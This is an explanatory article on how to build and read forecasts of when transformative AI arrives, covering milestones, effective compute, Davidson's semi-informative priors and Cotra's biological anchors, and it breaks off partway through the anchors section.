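# Structuring a personal estimate of when transformative AI will arrive

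## What a timeline estimate is and the ways to divide it

An AI timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches some stated, very high level of ability or impact. People use such estimates to plan careers, research and policy. A direct guess at the date gives other people little to check, so many forecasters split the question into parts, such as how fast computing power grows and how much of it an advanced AI would need, then estimate each part separately and combine the results. The final estimate depends on how they split the question as well as on the numbers they use.

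The milestone in much of this work is transformative AI (TAI), a term from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave three more concrete tests, and AI would qualify by meeting any one of them. The first is that AI can do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a change. The second is that AI can perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages. The third is that an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the change itself. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*,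 by Muehlhauser, reports that most readers pictured something much smaller. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, on which the Industrial Revolution made a far larger difference than the Black Death or the two world wars.

### Reading the curve

A complete estimate consists of a milestone, a probability distribution over dates, and any conditions attached to the estimate. People who summarize estimates misreport the distribution more often than the other parts.

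A hypothetical forecaster gives TAI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2080. These points lie on a cumulative curve, whose height at any year is the probability that TAI has arrived by then. A reader can use the curve to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. A review of timeline models by the research institute Epoch AI lists both the probability of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100 and the years in which each forecast passes 10%, 50% and 90%. Both describe the same curve, but survey respondents give different answers depending on whether the question asks for a probability or a year.

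The 50% year is the median. The chance that TAI arrives within a period is the curve's value at the end of the period minus its value at the start, so the invented forecaster gives 50% − 10% = 40% to the years 2030 to 2036. The curve is steepest at the most likely year, the mode. The mode usually falls before the median because timeline curves tend to climb early and then flatten into a long tail. A curve may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks TAI might never arrive.

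A forecaster's probabilities change as time passes, even if the forecaster learns nothing except that TAI hasn't arrived. If 2036 ends without TAI, that rules out the 50% probability originally assigned to arrival by then, and the chance of arrival by 2080 falls from 90% to (90 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 80%.

A second forecaster might have the same median, 2036, but put the 10% and 90% points at 2034 and 2039. Both forecasters would answer 2036 if asked for a single year. Yet the first sees a 10% chance that TAI arrives before 2030 and another 10% chance that it takes until after 2080, while the second considers both outcomes too unlikely to be worth much planning. A usable estimate therefore includes the 10th and 90th percentiles as well as the median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone's distribution should be broad, and he suspects that much of the public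 dispute comes from people quoting different parts of similar curves.

### Milestones and conditions

The AI Futures Project largely avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses narrower milestones. The table lists the five it tracks in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and later updates, from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
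| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research and development, which makes human researchers there unnecessary |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI beats the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates this researcher from the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human experts on nearly every cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI beats the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

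The order is a judgment, though a reasonable one. Ryan Greenblatt, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, thinks SAR probably comes below TED-AI because an AI could automate its own field while still being weak elsewhere, such as in vision. Greenblatt's definition of TED-AI is also stricter than the table's, since it requires the AI to work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost at most about five times as much.

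TAI has no fixed place in the table because it is defined by its effects on the world. Karnofsky meant it to be easier to satisfy than AGI, since an AI that is superhuman in a few important sciences could qualify. It could also arrive later than TED-AI if very capable systems took years to spread through the economy.

The term AGI is even looser. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* (2026), reports a dispute over whether a model already on the market met that definition. In another post in the newsletter, Cotra writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Cotra's own milestones are based on how much a sector's output would fall if all the humans were removed. AI reaches "adequacy"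 when some output would remain, "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the humans. Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on. Cotra places production later because it also requires physical skills and large numbers of robots.

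A person who says 2029 and a person who says 2038 may hold identical views, if the first date is for the Automated Coder, the second is for TAI, and both people expect about nine years between those milestones. Asking both about the same milestone would show whether they disagree.

The conditions placed on a forecast cause the same confusion, though less noticeably. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had never settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdown while their documentation implied the opposite. They then began forecasting on the condition that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had worded the condition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

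To get the overall chance of reaching a milestone from an estimate that assumes no slowdown, a reader has to account for the possibility of one. Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is 50% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 40% chance. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. Here again, two forecasters may agree on everything but quote different figures, because one assumes no slowdown and quotes 50% while the other quotes the overall 38%.

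### Effective compute

Many forecasts measure progress in units of computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a central estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

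Effective compute is the product of the two. At these rates, a developer who trains on 10²⁶ FLOP today will in two years have 5 × 5 = 25 times the compute and methods that are 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient. The new model will be as good as one trained with today's methods on 225 times the original compute, or 2.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Forecasters often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because growth rates can then be added. Here, about 0.7 OOMs a year from compute and 0.5 from algorithms add up to about 1.2 OOMs a year.

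The factor of three is much less certain than the factor of five. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a range of two to six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of about ten when all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 10-fold a year at the low end of that interval and 250-fold at the high end.

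The concept also has weaknesses. Much of the measured gain may come from better data, so the word "algorithmic" is partly inaccurate. Some improvements also help more at larger scale, which a single yearly factor doesn't capture. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The factor also depends on which test is used to define "the same performance".

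### Five ways to divide the question

Karnofsky complained in 2016 that researchers surveyed about AI gave more or less off-the-cuff dates, with little attempt to break the question into pieces that someone could investigate. Forecasters who did break it up have mostly used one of five structures, or some combination of them. The figures below are invented.

*A chance per year of effort.* The forecaster treats AI research as a series of attempts, each with a small chance *p* of success:

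P(success within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 2% chance of success each year gives about a 33% chance over twenty years. If an attempt is instead defined as a researcher-year or a given increase in compute, a growing field makes attempts faster. This structure requires almost no opinion about how AI works. Its weak point is *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which has to be estimated from other ambitious research efforts and from the fact that no attempt has succeeded so far.

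*A requirement compared with a growing supply.* Here the forecaster estimates how much effective compute would be enough to train the AI in question, perhaps by comparison with the human brain, and projects when a developer could afford it:

years to wait = OOMs still missing ÷ OOMs gained per year

If TAI requires 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than is available now, and the gap shrinks by 1.2 OOMs a year, it will close in five years. Nobody knows the requirement precisely, so the forecaster spreads probability over many possible values. The chance of TAI by a given year is the chance that TAI requires no more compute than is available that year. This method assumes that once there is enough compute, whatever else TAI needs will follow.

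*A chain of conditions.* The forecaster fixes a date, lists everything that must happen before it, and multiplies:

P(by the date) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions already hold, which is easy to forget when the conditions tend to succeed or fail together. Long chains of conditions produce small probabilities, so ten steps at 80% each leave 11%. The result is the probability for one date, a single point on the cumulative curve. To get the whole curve, a forecaster can give each condition its own distribution over dates and take the latest arrival. Epoch AI's review describes a model of this kind for simulating a human brain on a computer, where the conditions are hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience.

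*A measured trend extended to a threshold.* If some measure of AI ability has been doubling steadily, the forecaster picks the level that would amount to the milestone and counts the doublings left:

time to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

One such measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Growth from 16 hours to 2,048 hours, about a working year, requires seven doublings, which take 28 months if each takes four months. Measurements establish the present level and the doubling time reasonably well, but not the threshold. At that rate, an eightfold higher threshold makes the estimated date a year later. Lifland and his co-authors say in their August update that they do not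 know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

*A simulation in which AI speeds up its own development.* The other four structures can treat the pace of research as given from outside. In a simulation it depends on how good AI has already become:

progress this year = normal progress × speed-up from the AI available this year

In the earlier example, a gap of 6 OOMs closes in five years at 1.2 OOMs a year. If AI help multiplies that pace by 1, 1.25, 1.6 and 2 in successive years, the gap closes in about 3.6 years. Most of the disagreement is about how large the speed-up gets. Greenblatt points out that AI which makes a company's researchers work, in effect, five times faster does not necessarily make research five times faster, because experiments also need compute. New ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

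Forecasters combine these structures. For example, the AI Futures Project extends a measured trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, then runs a simulation to estimate when that much will be available.

### Monte Carlo sampling and mixtures

Each formula above takes single numbers, but a forecaster is unsure of nearly all of them. Monte Carlo sampling turns that uncertainty into a distribution over dates. A computer randomly draws a value for each input from the range the forecaster considers plausible, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. In the requirement example, one draw might be a gap of 5 OOMs closing at 1.4 OOMs a year, which takes 3.6 years, and another might be a gap of 7.5 OOMs closing at 1.0 OOM a year, which takes 7.5 years. The height of the cumulative curve at a given year is the share of draws that finish by then.

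The estimate depends on how probability is spread across each input's range. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses log-uniform distributions, under which a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The estimate also depends on whether the computer draws the inputs independently. If fast growth in compute and fast algorithmic progress tend to occur together, independent draws will produce too few very early and very late dates.

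Sampling deals with doubt inside a model. For doubt about which model to trust, forecasters use a mixture, a weighted average of several distributions:

P(by year *t*) = w₁ × P₁(by *t*) + w₂ × P₂(by *t*) + …, with weights that add up to 1

Suppose one model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040, another gives 5%, and the forecaster gives them weights of 70% and 30%. The combined probability is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 5%, or just over 50%, so the median of the mixture is about 2040. Averaging the two models' medians can give a very different date. If those medians were 2033 and 2110, their weighted average would be 2056.

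The rule for combining estimates also matters. Epoch AI used plain weighted averages of probabilities for models, but averaged odds geometrically for human judgments. The geometric method would turn the same 70% and 5% into about 43%. Epoch AI's reviewers found that their combined dates were even more sensitive to the choice of rule than to the weights.

Most forecasters adjust the model's output to account for what the model leaves out, and call the result their all-things-considered view. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, shifts the model's dates later, mainly because of possible undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

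## A chance per year of research: Davidson's semi-informative priors

The first of the five structures requires choosing a chance of success per year of effort. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out for Open Philanthropy how someone who knows almost nothing about AI might choose it. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. That year allowed a comparison with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, which put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.

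AGI here is close to the Top-Expert-Dominating AI defined earlier, but it must also cost no more than a human doing the same work.

### Laplace's rule and its generalisation

The method starts from a puzzle by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone who knows no astronomy has seen the sun rise on each of *N* days. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. These assumptions give a probability of (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2), which is the proportion of sunrises in the record after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

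If each year of AI research from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, there were 64 failures, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the ten-year figure drops to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

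Davidson kept the rule and changed the imaginary observations to one success and *m* − 1 failures, so that the first trial succeeds with chance 1/*m*. Laplace's rule is the case where *m* = 2. After *n* real failures, the record holds one success in *m* + *n* observations:

P(next trial succeeds) = 1 ÷ (*m* + *n*)

For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each trial fails. The next one fails with chance (*m* + *n* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *n*), the one after it with chance (*m* + *n*) ÷ (*m* + *n* + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves:

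P(at least one success in *k* more trials) = 1 − (*m* + *n* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence in question. Laplace's prior is "uninformative", while Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because he chooses *m* using general knowledge about how long ambitious projects take.

The number of imaginary successes, which can also vary, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial chance is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The chance for the next trial falls to 1/200 with one imaginary success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of a success. Davidson found the drop to 1/200 the most reasonable and preferred values between a half and one. At a first-trial chance of 1/300, the choice of value within that range changes the estimate for 2036 by less than one percentage point.

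### The calendar-year estimate

With *m* = 300 and one trial a year since 1956, there had been 64 failures by 2020 and there were 16 trials to go until 2036:

1 − 363 ÷ 379 ≈ 4.2%

In 2026 there have been 70 failures and ten trials remain:

1 − 369 ÷ 379 ≈ 2.6%

The estimate fell mainly because less time remains. The chance for a single year hardly moved, from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance over the sixteen years starting in 2026 is still about 4.2%. The calculation leaves out anything AI systems achieved in those six years, since it treats a year of rapid progress that stops short of AGI the same as a year in which every project failed. The median is also very late. Starting from 2020, the formula takes another 363 years to reach 50%.

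To choose *m*, Davidson looked at four reference classes, groups of past cases similar enough to AGI to suggest a base rate. The most relevant, in Davidson's view, was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Because these examples exclude failures, Davidson gave AGI only a 25% chance within a century of effort, which corresponds to *m* = 300. A more optimistic estimate, 50% within fifty years, would make the first-trial chance about 1/50.

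Two of the other classes set upper limits. Scientific fields were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, which suggests a first-trial chance below 1/100. History also contains very few developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might, and counting two of them gives a limit of 1/130. In the last class, mathematicians have solved notable open conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. This class has the best data but the weakest connection to AI. Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

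The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for different first-trial chances and starting dates. The last column applies the formula to the 70 failures up to 2026.

| First-trial chance | Start 2000, seen from 2020 | Start 1956, seen from 2020 | Start 1650, seen from 2020 | Start 1956, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
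| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The count of trials could start around 2000, by which time a billion dollars could, on one estimate, buy roughly the computing power of a human brain, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The starting date matters most when the chance of success on the first trial is high, because failure is then more surprising. Sixty-four failures cut a chance of 1/50 to 1/114, but a chance of 1/1,000 only to 1/1,064.

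People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, which is a reason to count the early years as less than full trials. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 trials, and the estimate at 1/300 stayed near 3%. Counting every year as a full trial would give about 7,000 trials before 1956 and lower the estimate to 0.2%.

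### Counting research effort or compute instead of years

Defining a trial as a calendar year doesn't account for the growth of the field, so Davidson tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total research done so far. This definition suits a field in which ideas get harder to find, and a forecaster who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher's year counted as an equal trial instead, exponential growth in the number of researchers would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years.

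The result depends on how fast AI research grows compared with other research. Davidson used 11% a year for AI, based on the number of published papers, and 4.3% for research in general, based on American data. At 11% growth, a field gets through about 10.5 increases of 1% each year, compared with 4.2 at the ordinary rate. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 failures become 159, the 16 remaining trials become 40, and the chance by 2036 nearly doubles:

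1 − 458 ÷ 498 ≈ 8%

Under a third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. To relate compute to research effort, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled in the same period, so Davidson treated five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of research effort. A tenfold increase in compute therefore counts as roughly 11 ordinary years.

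Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took nearly 18 orders of magnitude more compute than a dollar bought in 1956. Davidson assumed that by 2036 computing would be a hundred times cheaper and the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The chance of AGI is 7% with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger. Other versions, which use estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution, raised his central compute-based estimate to 15%.

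The lower spending assumption has turned out to be far too low. It implies a training run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036, which today's largest runs would reach in little more than a year at fivefold annual growth. Such growth also makes one calendar year count as nearly eight ordinary ones. With *m* = 300, the chance of AGI in the next year is then roughly 1.5%, about five times the calendar-year figure, so the choice of trial matters more in 2026 than it did in 2021.

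### The combined estimate

Davidson's central estimate is a weighted average of the versions, with starting weights of 30% each on calendar years, research effort and compute, and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that made AGI more likely by 2020, since it hadn't arrived by then. For example, if the probability of no AGI by 2020 was 50% under one version and 25% under another, equal starting weights become two-thirds and one-third.

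The central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious inputs give 1% and 5%, and aggressive inputs give 18% and 35%. Davidson also calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, so 4.6% is the better figure to quote in 2026.

### Objections and the remaining use

The choice of reference class is hard to defend against someone who prefers another, because no available data can settle who is right. Reviewers suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which might make AGI look far less likely. They also suggested the delay between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with the computer from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the choice makes a very large difference to the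 conclusions. Davidson accepted that reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. The calendar-year estimate is 4.2% when *m* is 300, 1.5% when it is 1,000 and 8.9% when it is 100.

AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, yet the basic model, which treats research as a series of equal lottery draws, makes that first year the most likely one. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must reach several independent goals, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two goals and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early decades to later ones. These versions make no assumption about how many goals remain, though. When Davidson assumed that a known number were still unmet in 2020, the estimate from even Laplace's generous rule fell from 20% with one goal left to 4% with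 two and 0.8% with three. Knowing how many goals remain can therefore change the estimate far more than the exact shape of the model does, and the method deliberately leaves that knowledge out.

In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term probabilities too high, since AI systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 people already dispute whether AGI has arrived, so the omission more plausibly makes the probabilities too low. The calendar-year formula gives a 0.27% chance of AGI in the coming year.

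Davidson replies that the method supplies only a starting point. Someone who starts at 5% can then ask how far evidence about AI itself should move that estimate up or down. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky used the estimates this way to answer people who find AGI this century too outlandish to take seriously. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%, compared with 13% from Davidson's model, and concluded that the further evidence did not have to meet an enormous burden of proof.

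By Bayes' rule, raising the probability of AGI by 2060 from 13% to 50% requires evidence about seven times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Raising the updated probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50% requires evidence about 21 times as probable if AGI arrives by that date as if it doesn't. That is a demanding standard, but the prior excludes everything AI systems have learned to do since 1956, so a forecaster can try to meet it with that evidence.

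A starting point matters less as other evidence gets better. Davidson noted that the method isn't useful when people can measure progress towards a goal and extrapolate it, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizons may be such a measure for AI, though the threshold is uncertain. Even before most of those measurements existed, staff at Epoch AI gave this model an average weight of 0.28, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's model based on biological computation. They still rated it the best of the models that rely on base rates rather than on the details of AI.

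In 2026 the model is most useful for checking arguments from past failure. Seventy years without AGI lower the chance of success per trial only from 1/300 to 1/370, so anyone who considers AGI very unlikely in the next decade must have thought it extremely hard from the beginning, or must have evidence about what current systems lack. At the other extreme, Laplace's rule with yearly trials starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year but now gives only 12% by 2036. A forecaster who gives 50% by that date is relying on the growth of research and compute or on what AI systems can already do, and a critic should examine that evidence.

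## Compute needed against compute affordable: Cotra's biological anchors

Davidson's prior leaves out how AI systems work. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the enormous amount of computation needed to train them. She asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Nobody had trained such an AI, so she estimated the requirement from biological quantities, which she called anchors, based on the human brain and the evolution that produced it.

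The milestone was AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. Growth is hard to translate into a number of arithmetic operations, so Cotra used a proxy. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she described it as a single trained model that would bring about the change if people ran copies of it everywhere. She didn't claim that transformative AI would definitely take this form. Her forecast is for the year when training such a model becomes affordable, and a developer might not train one until later.

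### The compute requirement

Cotra first estimated what training would cost with the methods of 2020. Most of her weight went to hypotheses in which the AI is a neural network about as powerful as a brain. For these, the cost is a product:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). *H* is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point. *D* is the number of data points.

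Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and supposed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, so *F* is about 10¹⁶. A network of the usual design running on that much computation would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that data needs grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which led to a median of about 22 trillion data points. With a horizon length of 32 seconds, the cost is:

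10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Cotra sampled a distribution for each factor instead of multiplying medians, and got about 10³¹.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This takes almost no time when the model is predicting the next word, but might take years if it has to run a company. Cotra thought values from one subjective second to several subjective years were all plausible, so she split the range into three bands and made each a separate hypothesis.

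Cotra bases her argument for long horizons on how quickly people learn. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. A model that transforms the economy would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. They would have to train a model to learn, as natural selection did with animals. Selection acted on the results of learning over whole generations, so the natural guess for *H* is months or years.

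There are several ways around this. People can reward a model immediately for steps they expect to help later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. A long decision can be a chain of short pieces of reasoning, each of which the model learns separately. Long-range skills may also need few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned to play 20-minute games using a horizon of about two minutes, because excellent fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

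Cotra also tried mixing horizons by a rule that gives a fixed share of the training data to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon length is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%, which changes the compute needed for training by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knew the share. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later review, likewise concluded that it is quite hard to make quantitative predictions from horizon length.

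Horizon length is a property of training and is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished model can do. A longer horizon length makes the AI more expensive and its arrival later, while a longer time horizon means the milestone is closer. A model trained mainly to predict the next word, with a horizon length of about a second, could have a time horizon of many hours if its skills carried over to longer work. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis depends on this carryover or on one of the other shortcuts.

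The other three hypotheses use biology differently:

- *Genome.* Evolution didn't search over every possible brain. It searched over genomes, which are much smaller, and the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Cotra therefore kept the brain-sized computation and a horizon of years but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸.
- *Lifetime.* A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra moved the median up a thousandfold because AI systems learn from far more data than people do, and because human technology tends to cost much more to make than its natural counterpart.
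- *Evolution.* Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. If 10²¹ creatures with the nervous system of a small worm were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The table gives the report's medians and weights, followed by the algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
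|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 1.7 weeks) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, long horizon (median about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs |
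| None of these | above the evolution anchor | 10% | – | – |

Summaries of the report don't always match it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, for example, gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

The lifetime median is 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra lowered the probability of compute requirements that developers could already have met. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have built one. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

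A similar argument counts against the genome hypothesis. Cotra estimated that training an ordinary network to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. If only a genome's worth of parameters mattered, it would have cost $2 million to $3 million, yet researchers had tried and failed.

Cotra set her weights by starting with the hypothesis that requires the most computation and working down. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough. As evidence, she pointed out that AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons, though its training took less computation than she thought animals' brains had performed in a single second of evolution. She gave 80% to the long-horizon network's amount or less, and about 35% to the three least demanding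 hypotheses together. These are judgments, and Cotra wrote that they would differ from person to person. She could see how someone might choose a number closer to a third instead of 80%.

### Whether brains are evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole procedure in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains and expected human-level machines around 2010. Yudkowsky thought that Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake with better arithmetic. He argued that evolution and AI researchers produce designs in such different ways that the computation used by one is no evidence of how much the other needs. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute, *Biological Anchors*, illustrates the difference by contrasting scientists in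 labs with nematodes getting eaten by other nematodes.

This objection is strongest against the evolution and lifetime anchors, which take their compute totals directly from biology, but together they have only 15% of the weight. The neural-network hypotheses take most of their numbers from machine learning. Biology enters mainly through *F*, the assumption that a transformative model needs roughly a brain's worth of computation per second. That assumption could still be badly wrong, and Cotra allowed for large errors in both directions.

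Even someone who accepts the evolution anchor can dispute its size. Animals evolved in a physical world, and Cotra counted only the computation in their nervous systems. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines* disputes her assumption that running the training environment takes little computation compared with running the model. Cotra argued that this is clearly true for a model that works only with text, code, images, audio and video. A model that needs a detailed simulated world might take more computation to train.

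### The compute a developer can afford

Cotra's projection starts in 2025, because she expected spending on training to jump before then and grow more slowly afterwards. It has three trends:

- *Hardware price.* A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the amount doubles every 2.5 years up to a limit of 10²⁴.
- *Willingness to spend.* The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which itself grows by 3% a year. Projects such as the Manhattan Project suggested the limit.
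- *Algorithmic progress.* The requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, until it reaches the limit in the table.

In OpenAI's study of an image-recognition test, which Davidson also used, algorithmic progress halved the compute required every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers could measure their progress on that test and aim at it directly, which they can't do with a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also reduced the 10% for "none of these" to 3% by 2100, to allow for a breakthrough that makes an otherwise impossible requirement achievable.

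### Combining requirement and supply

The probability that training is affordable in year *t* is a mixture over the hypotheses:

P(affordable by *t*) = Σ weight × P(requirement in *t* ≤ FLOP affordable in *t*)

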